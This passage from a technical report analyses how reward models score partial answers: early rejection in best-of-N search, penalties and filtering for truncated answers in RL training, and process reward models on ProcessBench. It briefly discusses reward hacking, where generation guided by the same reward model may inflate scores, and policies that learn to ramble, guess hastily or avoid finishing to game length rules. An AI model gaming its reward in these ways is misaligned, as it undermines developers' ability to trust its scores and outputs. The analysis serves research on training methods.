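| Speculative rejection, dropping half each round | 69.4% | 73.6% | 55.5% |

With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points. The gain was small for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes shorter answers and so goes through fewer rounds of rejection. For Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection beat best-of-3,840 by 14 points, more than would be expected from a method that only approximates best-of-N with less compute. Filtering at several stages may favour answers that read well throughout, which a single score at the end would not do.

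Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can continue unexpectedly. They expect the link between partial and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt, so a fixed rejection rate would be too cautious for some prompts and too aggressive for others. They suggest adapting the rate or using reward models that predict the expected final score.

### Conflicting measurements

*Adaptive Blockwise Search*, which uses more of its sampling budget on the opening, reports a strong correlation between partial and final scores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) also found a strong correlation in *InCo-DPO*. They were creating training data by letting a stronger model write the first few tokens of an answer, and wanted to know whether answers with good openings tend to be good. *TreeBoN*, however, reports almost no correlation and describes partial scores as chaotic.

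| Source | Reward model | Answers | Text scored | Correlation with final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ArmoRM | Five from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt | First 100 tokens | 0.81 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | DeBERTa, 0.3 billion parameters | From Llama-3.1-8B, for 50 HH-RLHF prompts, at most 128 tokens long | First 32 tokens | 0.51 |
| *Adaptive Blockwise Search* | Same | Same | First 96 tokens | 0.97 |
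| *TreeBoN* | A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model | Several for one AlpacaFarm prompt, at most 192 tokens long | First third | Close to zero |

These results differ in their models, their data and what goes into the correlation. A high correlation does not necessarily mean that the reward model can predict how an answer will turn out.

### How much correlation comes without foresight

The opening is part of the finished answer, so some correlation is mechanical. Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, give a toy model that shows how much. Suppose each token adds an independent random amount to the score, always with the same variance $v$. The partial score $P$ is the sum over the first $\tau$ tokens, and the final score $F$ is the sum over all $L$. The two sums share only the first $\tau$ terms, so their covariance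 is $\tau v$, and

$$\rho(P,F) = \frac{\tau v}{\sqrt{\tau v}\,\sqrt{L v}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{L}}.$$

The correlation at fraction $f$ of the length is therefore $\sqrt{f}$. It is 0.5 a quarter of the way through the answer and 0.71 halfway through, even though in this model the opening contains no information about the rest.

Cheshmi and colleagues report that their measured correlations follow this curve, and they treat the fit as support for early rejection. A score with no foresight would also be expected to follow it. The first result from *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, 0.51 after 32 of 128 tokens, is very close to the toy model's 0.50. After 96 tokens, the measured figure was 0.97, higher than the toy model's 0.87. Some of this difference may come from answers that had already ended by then.

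A mechanical correlation can still be useful. In the toy model, a draft that is ahead halfway through keeps its lead on average, so dropping the drafts that are behind is the right policy. Sun and colleagues in effect tested this by replacing the reward model with the average log-probability the language model gave to the tokens written so far. Even with only this running average as its score, speculative rejection found answers with a higher average probability than best-of-3,840 did, and was about 40 times faster. However, tokens in a real draft are not independent, and a predictable opening probably tends to have a predictable continuation.

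Mixing prompts can raise the correlation further, because some prompts receive high scores whatever the answer and others receive low ones. Suppose the prompt adds the same amount to the partial and the final score, and the variance of this amount across prompts is three times the variance of scores among answers to one prompt. The overall correlation is then 0.75 even if partial scores are useless for comparing answers to the same prompt, and 0.83 if the correlation within each prompt is 0.3. Speculative rejection only compares drafts for the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt is the relevant one. Wang and colleagues plotted answers to all their prompts together, but Sun and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each of 100 prompts and found a positive relationship.

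Short answers also inflate the figure of 0.81. Wang and colleagues note that if an answer has fewer than 100 tokens, the partial answer is the whole answer, so the two scores are identical. If 30% of the answers were that short and the others had a correlation of 0.71, the combined correlation would be about 0.80, assuming both groups had the same average and spread. The actual share of short answers may be quite different.

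TreeBoN's result is harder to explain, because the toy model predicts a correlation of 0.58 after a third of an answer, but the measured correlation was close to zero. The toy model treats the score as a running total, whereas a reward model scores each prefix afresh. Rashid and colleagues proved that training on complete answers leaves the scores of prefixes undetermined. Later text can therefore cancel the opening's effect on the score. The result comes from a single prompt, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

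### Losing the best draft despite a high correlation

Suppose a system writes eight drafts, scores them half-way and drops the lower half.

| Draft | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Final score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Seven of the eight drafts finish with the same score they had half-way, and the correlation between half-way and final scores is 0.79. But the system drops D, which would have been the best, and returns H. The result of best-of-N depends on only one draft, so a high correlation across all eight doesn't guarantee that the system keeps the best one.

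The loss here is small, because H is nearly as good as D. With more drafts, the best one is also usually less likely to be discarded, since it tends to be far above average and some of that advantage shows in its partial score. If partial and final scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.71, dropping half of 100 drafts removes the eventual winner only about 1% of the time, and keeping only the top eighth removes it about 20% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, dropping half removes it about 8% of the time and keeping the top eighth about 45%. Mild rejection can therefore work even when partial scores predict final scores rather poorly, but aggressive rejection requires partial scores that predict them well.

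This helps to explain why *TreeBoN* found no benefit from an earlier version of speculative rejection, while Sun and colleagues reported savings. In *TreeBoN*'s comparison, GPT-4 preferred speculative rejection's answers to those of best-of-N 49.7% of the time at a maximum length of 192 tokens and 48.8% at 384, with standard errors of 2.9 points. But both methods had the same number of tokens, so speculative rejection could start only 19 drafts to best-of-N's 16. Even if it never discarded its best draft, the best of 19 would have a higher reward than the best of 16 only 54% of the time. GPT-4 does not always agree with the reward model either, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit. Sun and colleagues instead held the hardware fixed, which let speculative rejection start far more drafts than best-of-N.

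### A guarantee and its assumptions

Cheshmi and colleagues apply early rejection in a beam search for mathematical reasoning. A process reward model scores each candidate step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The system completes only the top quarter of candidates, then samples four continuations from each.

They also prove a bound on the risk of dropping the best candidate. Let $P_i$ be the partial score of candidate $i$, $F_i$ its score when the step is complete, and $i^*$ the candidate with the highest $F_i$. With $N$ candidates,

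$$\Pr(\text{the search drops } i^*) \le (N-1)\,e^{-\Delta^2/4\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the expected partial score of $i^*$ and that of its closest rival, and $\sigma$ measures the noise. The proof assumes that:

- the final score is an increasing function of the partial score, plus noise
- the noise is independent between candidates and rarely takes extreme values (technically, it is sub-Gaussian)
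- the expected partial scores put the candidates in the same order as their expected final scores, with $\Delta$ above zero.

The assumption about order means that the best candidate is already ahead, on average, when the search makes its cut, which is much of what would have to be proved to guarantee early rejection. The assumption also fits the search badly, because four continuations of the same prefix all have the same expected partial score before the language model writes them. $\Delta$ is then zero, and the bound becomes $N-1$, which is too large to limit a probability.

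The bound is useful only when the gap is large relative to the noise. With 64 candidates and a gap of twice the noise, the bound is 23, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the bound to fall to 5%, the gap must be 5.3 times the noise. Cheshmi and colleagues recommend checking that the gap comfortably exceeds the noise, which is a much weaker condition. They also say the risk falls exponentially with the length of the prefix, but length does not appear in the bound, so the claim holds only if $\Delta^2/\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to length.

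They report a correlation of 0.78 between partial and full-step scores at 32 tokens and more than 0.9 at 64. In the toy model, 0.78 at 32 tokens would mean that a step is about 53 tokens long. If so, many steps were already complete at 64 tokens, and their scores at that point were full-step scores.

Cheshmi and colleagues state that early rejection reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with no loss of accuracy, but their detailed results are mixed. On the SAT-MATH and MATH-500 benchmarks, early rejection lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B in all 45 comparisons. The loss was often under one percentage point with 64 candidates, but with four candidates and rejection after 32 tokens, accuracy on SAT-MATH fell from 37.1% to 30.8%. Scoring a longer prefix did not always help. With the smaller of the two reward models, Llama did worse when rejection came after 128 tokens than after 64,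 whatever the number of candidates.

For Qwen2.5-3B, however, discarding weak drafts after 64 or 128 tokens raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons, in one case from 58.8% to 66.1%. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute such gains to wider exploration, because Qwen tends to write long, meandering solutions. Accurate forecasts of full-step scores can't explain the gains, because perfect forecasts would have kept the same candidates as the ordinary search. The researchers also warn that early rejection may fail on tasks where a draft's value emerges late, such as creative writing or code that involves backtracking.

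### Choosing where to cut

*TreeBoN* tracks the scores of two winning answers sentence by sentence. In one, an explanation of variance, the score dropped by 6.13 after a sentence that introduced a formula and ended with a colon. Two sentences later, as the answer began to define the symbols, the score rose by 4.12. An answer that stops at a colon is bad if judged as complete, so a system that scored this draft at that point could easily have discarded it for a weaker draft that had just finished a sentence.

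Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, try to avoid such moments by choosing the cuts according to the text. Their method, CARDS, uses the language model's uncertainty about the next token, measured by the entropy

$$H(t) = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one continuation is nearly certain, as in the middle of a fixed phrase, and high when many are plausible. Language models tend to be uncertain at the start of a new unit of meaning. When the entropy reaches a threshold, CARDS therefore ends the current segment just before the next token. It also ends any segment that grows too long, for example beyond 32 tokens.

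The reward model then scores the whole answer up to the cut. If the score $r$ reaches a target $\tau_r$, CARDS keeps the new segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability $e^{(r-\tau_r)/\beta}$ or rejects it and samples another. With $\beta = 0.7$, the value used in the experiments, a segment that leaves the answer one point below the target has a 24% chance of being kept. The target rises as the answer gets longer.

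Li and colleagues compared these cuts with cuts at fixed lengths on pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. The table gives the ranking accuracy of the partial scores and their correlation with the final scores.

| Text scored | Accuracy, entropy cuts | Accuracy, fixed cuts | Correlation, entropy cuts | Correlation, fixed cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 65.6% | 50.5% | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Half of the answer | 67.5% | 52.6% | 0.94 | 0.66 |
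| All but the last segment | 67.9% | 53.3% | 0.96 | 0.76 |

The accuracy figures are better evidence than the correlations, because each pair compares two answers to the same prompt, while the correlations mix prompts. With fixed cuts, accuracy was barely above chance even when only the last segment was missing, which suggests that this reward model depends heavily on how the text ends. However, the comparison does not hold length constant, because entropy segments vary in length. Half of the segments may not be half of the tokens, and if an answer had only one segment, the whole answer would count as its opening. When *TreeBoN* applied the same entropy threshold to its single prompt, the correlation rose slightly but remained very weak.

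With a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, CARDS produced 100 answers in 76 minutes, compared with 235 for best-of-20, and GPT-4 rated its answers slightly higher, at 6.28 out of 10 against 5.80. With Mistral-7B, the average reward rose from 7.61 to 12.49, but GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. As with ARGS, the same reward model guided generation and scored the answers, so part of the rise in reward may be reward hacking, a risk that Li and colleagues acknowledge.

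*TreeBoN* keeps fixed cuts and changes the score instead. It uses a second language model that developers have tuned directly on preference pairs, a technique known as direct preference optimisation. Each token earns credit according to how much more likely the tuned model finds it than the original model does:

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \sum_k w_k \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

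Here $\pi^*$ is the tuned model, $\pi$ is the original one, and the weight $w_k$ shrinks as the answer grows, so early tokens count most. The search starts with 128 openings, keeps the best quarter, and writes four continuations of each, repeating the last two steps until the answers are complete. It then uses an ordinary reward model to choose the final answer.

GPT-4 preferred the resulting answers to those of best-of-128 in 63.6% of cases when the maximum length was 192 tokens, but in only 51.3% when it was 768 tokens. When an ordinary reward model guided the same search, the win rate was between 50.5% and 53.0% at every length. The search therefore did barely better than best-of-N when it relied on the partial scores that TreeBoN calls chaotic.

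## Answers cut off at the length limit

Guided decoding and early rejection score partial answers deliberately, but reward models can also receive them unintentionally during training. Developers cap the length of each answer to use their hardware efficiently, and the policy sometimes reaches the cap before it writes the *end-of-text token*, which marks an answer as finished. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual solution is to use the reward model's score only when that token is present, and otherwise to penalize the policy for writing too much.

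### Replacing the score with a penalty

In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Each continuation was 24 tokens long, and any without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 received a fixed reward of −1. Human raters saw only continuations that passed this test, cut at the full stop, so the reward model learned only from judgements of these continuations.

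The original program ran the reward model on every output, then overwrote the scores of those without a proper ending. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of the code, describes this procedure.

The reason is clearest in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which replicates OpenAI's later work on summarising Reddit posts. Their reward model's training loss uses only the score at the end-of-text token, so they call the reward of a summary without that token "undefined". This is a practical example of what Rashid and colleagues proved about prefixes. The replacement score is again −1, which Huang and colleagues suspect OpenAI used too. It is also meant to encourage summaries that end within the limit of 53 tokens.

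Huang and colleagues found that scores before the final token were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. In one of their examples, a summary ends with "leave me alone?". The reward model's score is −4.63 after "leave", −3.93 after "me", −1.83 after "alone", 0.24 after the question mark and 0.65 after the end-of-text token. If the length limit had cut the summary off four tokens earlier, it would have scored more than five points lower.

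A fixed penalty can also be too mild. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores so that summaries written by people averaged zero. On two sample posts, a policy that had not yet been through reinforcement learning wrote finished summaries that scored −3.4 and −4.0, so it would have scored higher by leaving them unfinished and receiving the fixed −1. After training, finished summaries of the same posts scored 2.9 and 1.3, so the penalty would then have lowered the score. The original language model reached the length limit on both posts, and its raw scores were −6.7 and −7.4. Replacing those scores with −1 would have raised them, but the texts also rambled, so the missing ending may not be the main reason they scored low.

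The effect of the penalty is hard to isolate. Huang and colleagues observed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always stopped within its 48-token limit, as expected if the penalty worked. But they attribute their own models' reliable endings to earlier training on human-written summaries that ended with a distinct end-of-text token. They justify the penalty by how the reward model was trained, and they ran their on/off test on reward rescaling instead of the penalty.

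Later systems vary the rule. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training framework, also reads the reward only at the end-of-text token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the reward of a truncated answer to a large negative number such as −10, so a poor finished answer is much less likely to score lower. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's library of training tools, recommends subtracting a fixed amount from the reward model's score instead of replacing it. Subtraction discourages missing endings but keeps the score differences between truncated answers. A summary cut after "leave" would still score almost five points below one cut after the question mark.

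Huang and colleagues still score prefixes during training. The algorithm they used requires a second model, the *value model*, to predict the final reward after every token. They start it as a copy of the reward model, even though they call that model's mid-answer scores invalid, and then train it on the outcomes of finished summaries.

### When a rule checks the answer

Training on mathematics often uses software, rather than a learned reward model, to compare the final answer with the correct one. A solution cut off at the length limit has no final answer, and the simplest rule is to mark it wrong.

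Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in their paper on *DAPO*, a system for training reasoning models, that penalizing cut-off answers adds noise. The policy's reasoning may be sound and only need more room, yet training makes that reasoning less likely. The label records whether the solution succeeded within the length limit, but the policy learns from it as if it showed whether the reasoning was correct so far.

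Their training algorithm samples 16 solutions to each problem and gives a correct one a reward of 1 and any other a reward of −1. It then calculates each solution's *advantage*,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})},$$

and makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Yu and colleagues tried two changes. *Overlong filtering* removes cut-off solutions from the loss, so they push the policy in neither direction. The other change is a graded penalty, added to the ordinary reward of a solution $y$ with length $|y|$:

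$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } |y| > 20{,}480. \end{cases}$$

Generation stops at 20,480 tokens. A correct solution of 18,432 tokens gets half the full reward, and one that ends just before the limit gets almost none. A cut-off solution scores −2, while a short wrong one scores −1.

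On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 30% with the basic algorithm. Filtering raised this to 36%, an unrelated change to 38%, and the graded penalty to 41%. Two further changes brought the full system to 50%. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so these figures do not show what the graded penalty would do alone. The competition has only 30 problems, so the penalty's three-point gain is about one problem. Hugging Face now offers both filtering and the graded penalty as standard settings.

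### Whether filtering helps depends on the cap

The most systematic comparison is in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which raised the cap in four stages and tested filtering against a negative reward at each. At 8,000 tokens, where the cap initially cut off about 30% of solutions, filtering clearly helped. The gain was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost nil at 24,000. At 32,000, penalising cut-off solutions worked better:

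| Final training stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, tested with 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 62.3% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Penalty, tested with 32,000 tokens | 71.4% | 63.5% | 53.5% | 48.0% |
| Filtering, tested with 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 64.5% | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| Penalty, tested with 64,000 tokens | 73.0% | 64.8% | 54.5% | 48.7% |

The AIME differences are at most 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 1 point. The three-point lead on the newer version of LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is more convincing.

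*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* attributes the reversal to more concise reasoning. Another explanation is that the label became accurate. The main tests allowed 32,000 tokens, so a solution that overran an 8,000-token limit in training might have succeeded in the tests, but one that overran 32,000 would have failed there too. This can't be the whole explanation, because training with the penalty still gave slightly better results when the tests allowed 64,000 tokens.

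*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found that the benefit of filtering depends on the cap. Filtering helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000, where most of the cut-off answers were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so there was less good reasoning to protect. The evidence at low caps is mixed, however. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, saw no clear benefit at 8,000 tokens. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trained a model to use programming tools while solving mathematics problems, also found no benefit, and filtering increased the share of answers that exceeded the cap.

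### What each rule encourages

Suppose that of 16 solutions to a problem, three are right, nine are wrong and four reach the length cap. The table gives the advantage of each kind, ignoring any length penalty on finished solutions. In the last row, the mean and standard deviation cover only finished solutions.

| Treatment of cut-off solutions | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward as a wrong answer (−1) | 2.08 | −0.48 | −0.48 |
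| Heavier penalty (−2) | 1.89 | −0.13 | −1.13 |
| Left out of training | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

The table omits scoring the fragment as it stands because an answer-checker has no answer to check. A reward model or a judge model can score a fragment, but then the policy loses little by never finishing. If longer text also tends to score higher, we would expect the policy to elaborate endlessly.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports runaway answer length, though not from a direct test of this rule. The researchers rewarded a model's reasoning according to written criteria. Without a length penalty, answers kept growing until training became unstable, with no corresponding gain in accuracy. When the researchers rewarded only the outcome, answers shrank to almost nothing.

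Rewarding only correctness can lengthen a model's work. In *Learning to Route in Visual Space via Multi-Step Embedding Retrieval* (2026), a model searches for an image in several steps, and training on correctness alone made its searches longer and more likely to exhaust their budget. Subtracting 0.02 from the reward for each step shortened the searches without reducing accuracy on the hardest test set, but subtracting 0.05 reduced accuracy.

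Penalising cut-off answers encourages the policy to finish in time, but a heavier penalty than for a wrong answer also encourages guessing. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and −2 for none, with a further penalty for excessive length. Suppose a policy close to the cap has a 10% chance of being right if it guesses now. If it continues, it has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer in time and a 70% chance of being cut off. Ignoring the length penalty, guessing scores −0.8 on average and continuing scores −1.1, so guessing is better. If a missing answer scored −1 instead, continuing would average −0.4 and would be better than guessing.

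When many solutions are cut off, penalizing them heavily can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and a cut-off solution −2. If one solution in 16 is right, five are wrong and ten are cut off, the average reward is −1.5. The wrong answers score above this average, so training makes them more likely.

It is well documented that models write shorter responses under a length penalty. *PAEC* (2026) capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and those without a final answer could receive no reward. About a tenth of responses exceeded the cap at first, and fewer did as training went on. *VL Norm* (2025) compared DAPO's two changes on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. The graded penalty produced the shortest responses, which limited the policy's exploration and performance.

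But a shorter answer is not necessarily hurried. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) deliberately gives zero reward to any answer above a length threshold, because this simple rule can shorten answers with little loss of accuracy. Hurried guessing is so far a prediction based on how the rewards are calculated. To confirm it, researchers would have to find a policy abandoning reasoning that it could have completed correctly.

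Leaving cut-off answers out of training favours them over wrong answers, as the last row of the table shows. A wrong answer has a negative advantage and a cut-off one has an advantage of zero, so on a problem that the policy can't solve, hitting the length limit is better than finishing. The policy can therefore be expected to become indifferent to finishing, or even to avoid it when the answer would probably be wrong.

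Several experiments fit this prediction. In *VL Norm*'s comparison, filtering produced the longest answers. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which studied models that write code, found that answers grew towards the cap faster when it left out more cut-off answers. Performance rose quickly, then declined. In *rStar2-Agent*, keeping the negative reward reduced repetition.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found that repetitive answers that never ended made up a smaller share of overlong answers when filtering was on, which appears to contradict the result above. But this share can fall even if repetition doesn't decrease, if filtering leads the policy to write more long, sound answers that the cap cuts off.

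A tight cap can instead make answers shorter. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* found this with filtering at 8,000 tokens, probably because only solutions that fit under the cap can earn a positive advantage, so training favours compact reasoning. In the 8,000-token stage of *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 dropped from 48.4% to 44.6%. The shorter reasoning helped later, with accuracy reaching 56.7% after the 16,000-token stage, compared with 51.8% for a run that had skipped the 8,000-token stage.

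*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* proposes a compromise between filtering out all cut-off answers and filtering out none. It leaves out a cut-off answer only if the answer is not incorrect and does not repeat itself. Training was more stable than with either extreme, and final performance was higher. The method still requires a judgement of the unfinished answer, but a much coarser one than a reward model's score.

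## Finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning

The compromise in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* depends on knowing whether a cut-off answer is already incorrect. Process reward models are meant to judge this after every step. Their accuracy depends largely on where their training labels come from. Published accuracy figures may not apply to unfinished work, because many tests let the scorer read the whole solution, including later steps that an unfinished one would lack.

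### Where the labels come from

For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues asked people to label each step of a solution as positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion). The training set covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers favoured solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, because the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. They used labels only up to the first mistake. Labels like these measure whether a solution is correct so far, mixed with some judgement of whether each step is sensible.

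Math-Shepherd labels need no annotators, because Wang and colleagues compute them by checking rollouts against the known answer (for code, a set of tests can replace the answer). The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any rollout succeeds. Both measure the solver's chances of success. With unlimited rollouts, the hard label would match a definition in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), which counts a step as correct if at least one correct solution contains it. That definition assumes that a solution with an incorrect step never reaches the right answer, which is often untrue on hard problems.

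Developers can also ask a strong language model whether each step is correct. These labels do not depend on how the solution might continue, but they contain the model's mistakes.

Suppose a problem asks for the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 19, which is 100. The first step gives the count as nine instead of ten. In five of eight rollouts, the solver ignores the count, adds the numbers one by one and gets 100. In the other three, it multiplies nine by the average, 10, and gets 90. The soft label is 0.63 and the hard label is 1, but a human annotator would mark the step as negative.

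A weak solver can cause the opposite error. Suppose the problem is to count the numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The first step correctly counts 500 multiples of 2, 333 of 3 and 200 of 5. To finish, the solver has to subtract the overlap between each pair of groups, then add back the numbers that belong to all three, which gives 734. A solver that never adds them back gets 701 in every rollout, so both labels are 0 even though the step is correct.

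### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of this ability. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open-weight language models to problems from four datasets. GSM8K is the easiest, followed by MATH, while OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH include olympiad problems. For each solution, the scorer must name the earliest step that contains a mistake or state that there is none.

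Experts with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the mistakes, using a reference solution. Three experts had to agree on each solution. If the first three did not, the researchers added up to two more, and dropped the solution if there was still no agreement. They discarded about 30% of solutions in all. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three experts had agreed on only 47.8%. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the most debatable steps, and a scorer would probably do worse on an unfiltered set.

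Experts found a mistake in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Rollout labels are therefore less trustworthy on harder problems, where a right answer is weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound.

The benchmark's score combines two accuracies. Let $a_e$ be the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer names exactly the right step, and $a_c$ the share of sound solutions in which it finds no mistake. Then

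$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

A scorer that never reports a mistake gets an $F_1$ of zero, no matter how many error-free solutions it accepts. This report gives $F_1$ on a scale from 0 to 100.

A process reward model scores each step, so researchers need a rule for identifying the first mistake from those scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the mistake. For reward models whose scores have no natural threshold, Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on GSM8K and applied it to the harder problems too. Nikulkov tests models trained only on outcomes by measuring how much the score changes from the end of one step to the end of the next.

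$F_1$ is much stricter than accuracy on individual steps, because a single false alarm means the model has misjudged a whole correct solution. A model that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, would accept only 63% of correct nine-step solutions.

### Trained reward models and prompted judges

In the original tests, the open-weight reward models from other teams scored between 26.6 and 42.1. A model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. Among the language models used as judges, OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest at 87.9, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored only 5.1.

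Judge models have an advantage in this test because they read the entire solution and write out their reasoning before they answer. A typical process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a step depends only on the problem and the steps up to that point, even when researchers feed in the complete solution and collect all the scores in one pass. Its results are therefore direct evidence about unfinished work, unlike the judges' results.

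Later results come from three papers. Zhang and colleagues (2025) released two process reward models in the same paper that compared success labels with human labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that also reads the later steps. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models as judges and trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write assessments of solutions.

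| Scorer | Year of test | Reads later steps | Average $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd reward model, 7B | 2024 | No | 31.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 7B | 2024 | No | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 2024 | No | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 2024 | Yes | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview as judge | 2024 | Yes | 71.5 |
| o1-mini as judge | 2024 | Yes | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 2025 | No | 73.5 |
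| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 2025 | No | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | Yes | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, no special training | 2026 | Yes | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 2026 | Yes | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 2026 | Yes | 79.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | 2026 | Yes | 84.9 |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Sonnet 5. These scores don't show that the Claude models are worse than o1-mini at finding errors, because the tests were different. Zheng and colleagues asked o1-mini only for the position of the first mistake, whereas Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked the Claude models to label every step and counted badly formatted answers as wrong. Some of the remaining errors may also be disagreements about what counts as a mistake.

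Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found signs of such a disagreement when they trained one version of Qwen3-4B on PRM800K and another on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean version scored 74.9 on ProcessBench, against 83.0 for the PRM800K version. On Hard2Verify, a benchmark of difficult open-ended proofs, the Lean version did better, with 72.8% against 63.1%. The Lean labels mark any unjustified step as wrong, whereas ProcessBench does so only if the gap affects the solution's validity. The researchers think this explains most of the ProcessBench difference, but they haven't tested it directly.

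A high score on short solutions also doesn't guarantee that a model can judge long proofs. On proofs for olympiad problems, the version trained on PRM800K distinguished fully correct proofs from others with 57.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 85.4%.

A reward model with a good $F_1$ can still raise many false alarms. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the mistake in 64.8% of flawed solutions and correctly accepted 78.8% of sound ones. Suppose a policy wrote 1,000 solutions to problems of similar difficulty, and 900 were sound. At those rates, the reward model would find the mistake in about 65 of the 100 flawed solutions and wrongly flag about 190 of the sound ones. A developer who discarded every flagged solution would discard mostly sound ones.

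Another benchmark, *PRMBench* (2025), tests particular kinds of fault. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model altered the steps of existing solutions, and people then checked the changes. The benchmark groups the faults under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Simplicity covers faults such as redundant steps, which a scorer should accept if it measures only whether the work so far is correct. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 56.4 on simplicity, 68.2 on soundness and 73.5 on sensitivity in the results that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues collected.

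Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured how often models found the first altered step in PRMBench. The four commercial judges found it between 47.1% and 48.6% of the time, and the untrained Qwen3-4B found it 42.5% of the time. Models this different rarely get such similar scores unless something about the test limits them all. Perhaps the judges often disagree with the labels about which step is at fault.

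### Rollout labels against judge labels

Zhang and colleagues compared three reward models trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On ProcessBench, the one trained on human labels had an average $F_1$ of 56.5, the one trained on a judge model's labels 46.5, and the one trained on rollout labels 40.1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, labeled the same 860,000 solutions that had received rollout labels. None of the reward models could see later steps when scoring a step.

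The averages hide a large difference between easy and hard problems:

| Training labels | GSM8K: mistakes located | GSM8K: sound solutions cleared | OlympiadBench: mistakes located | OlympiadBench: sound solutions cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
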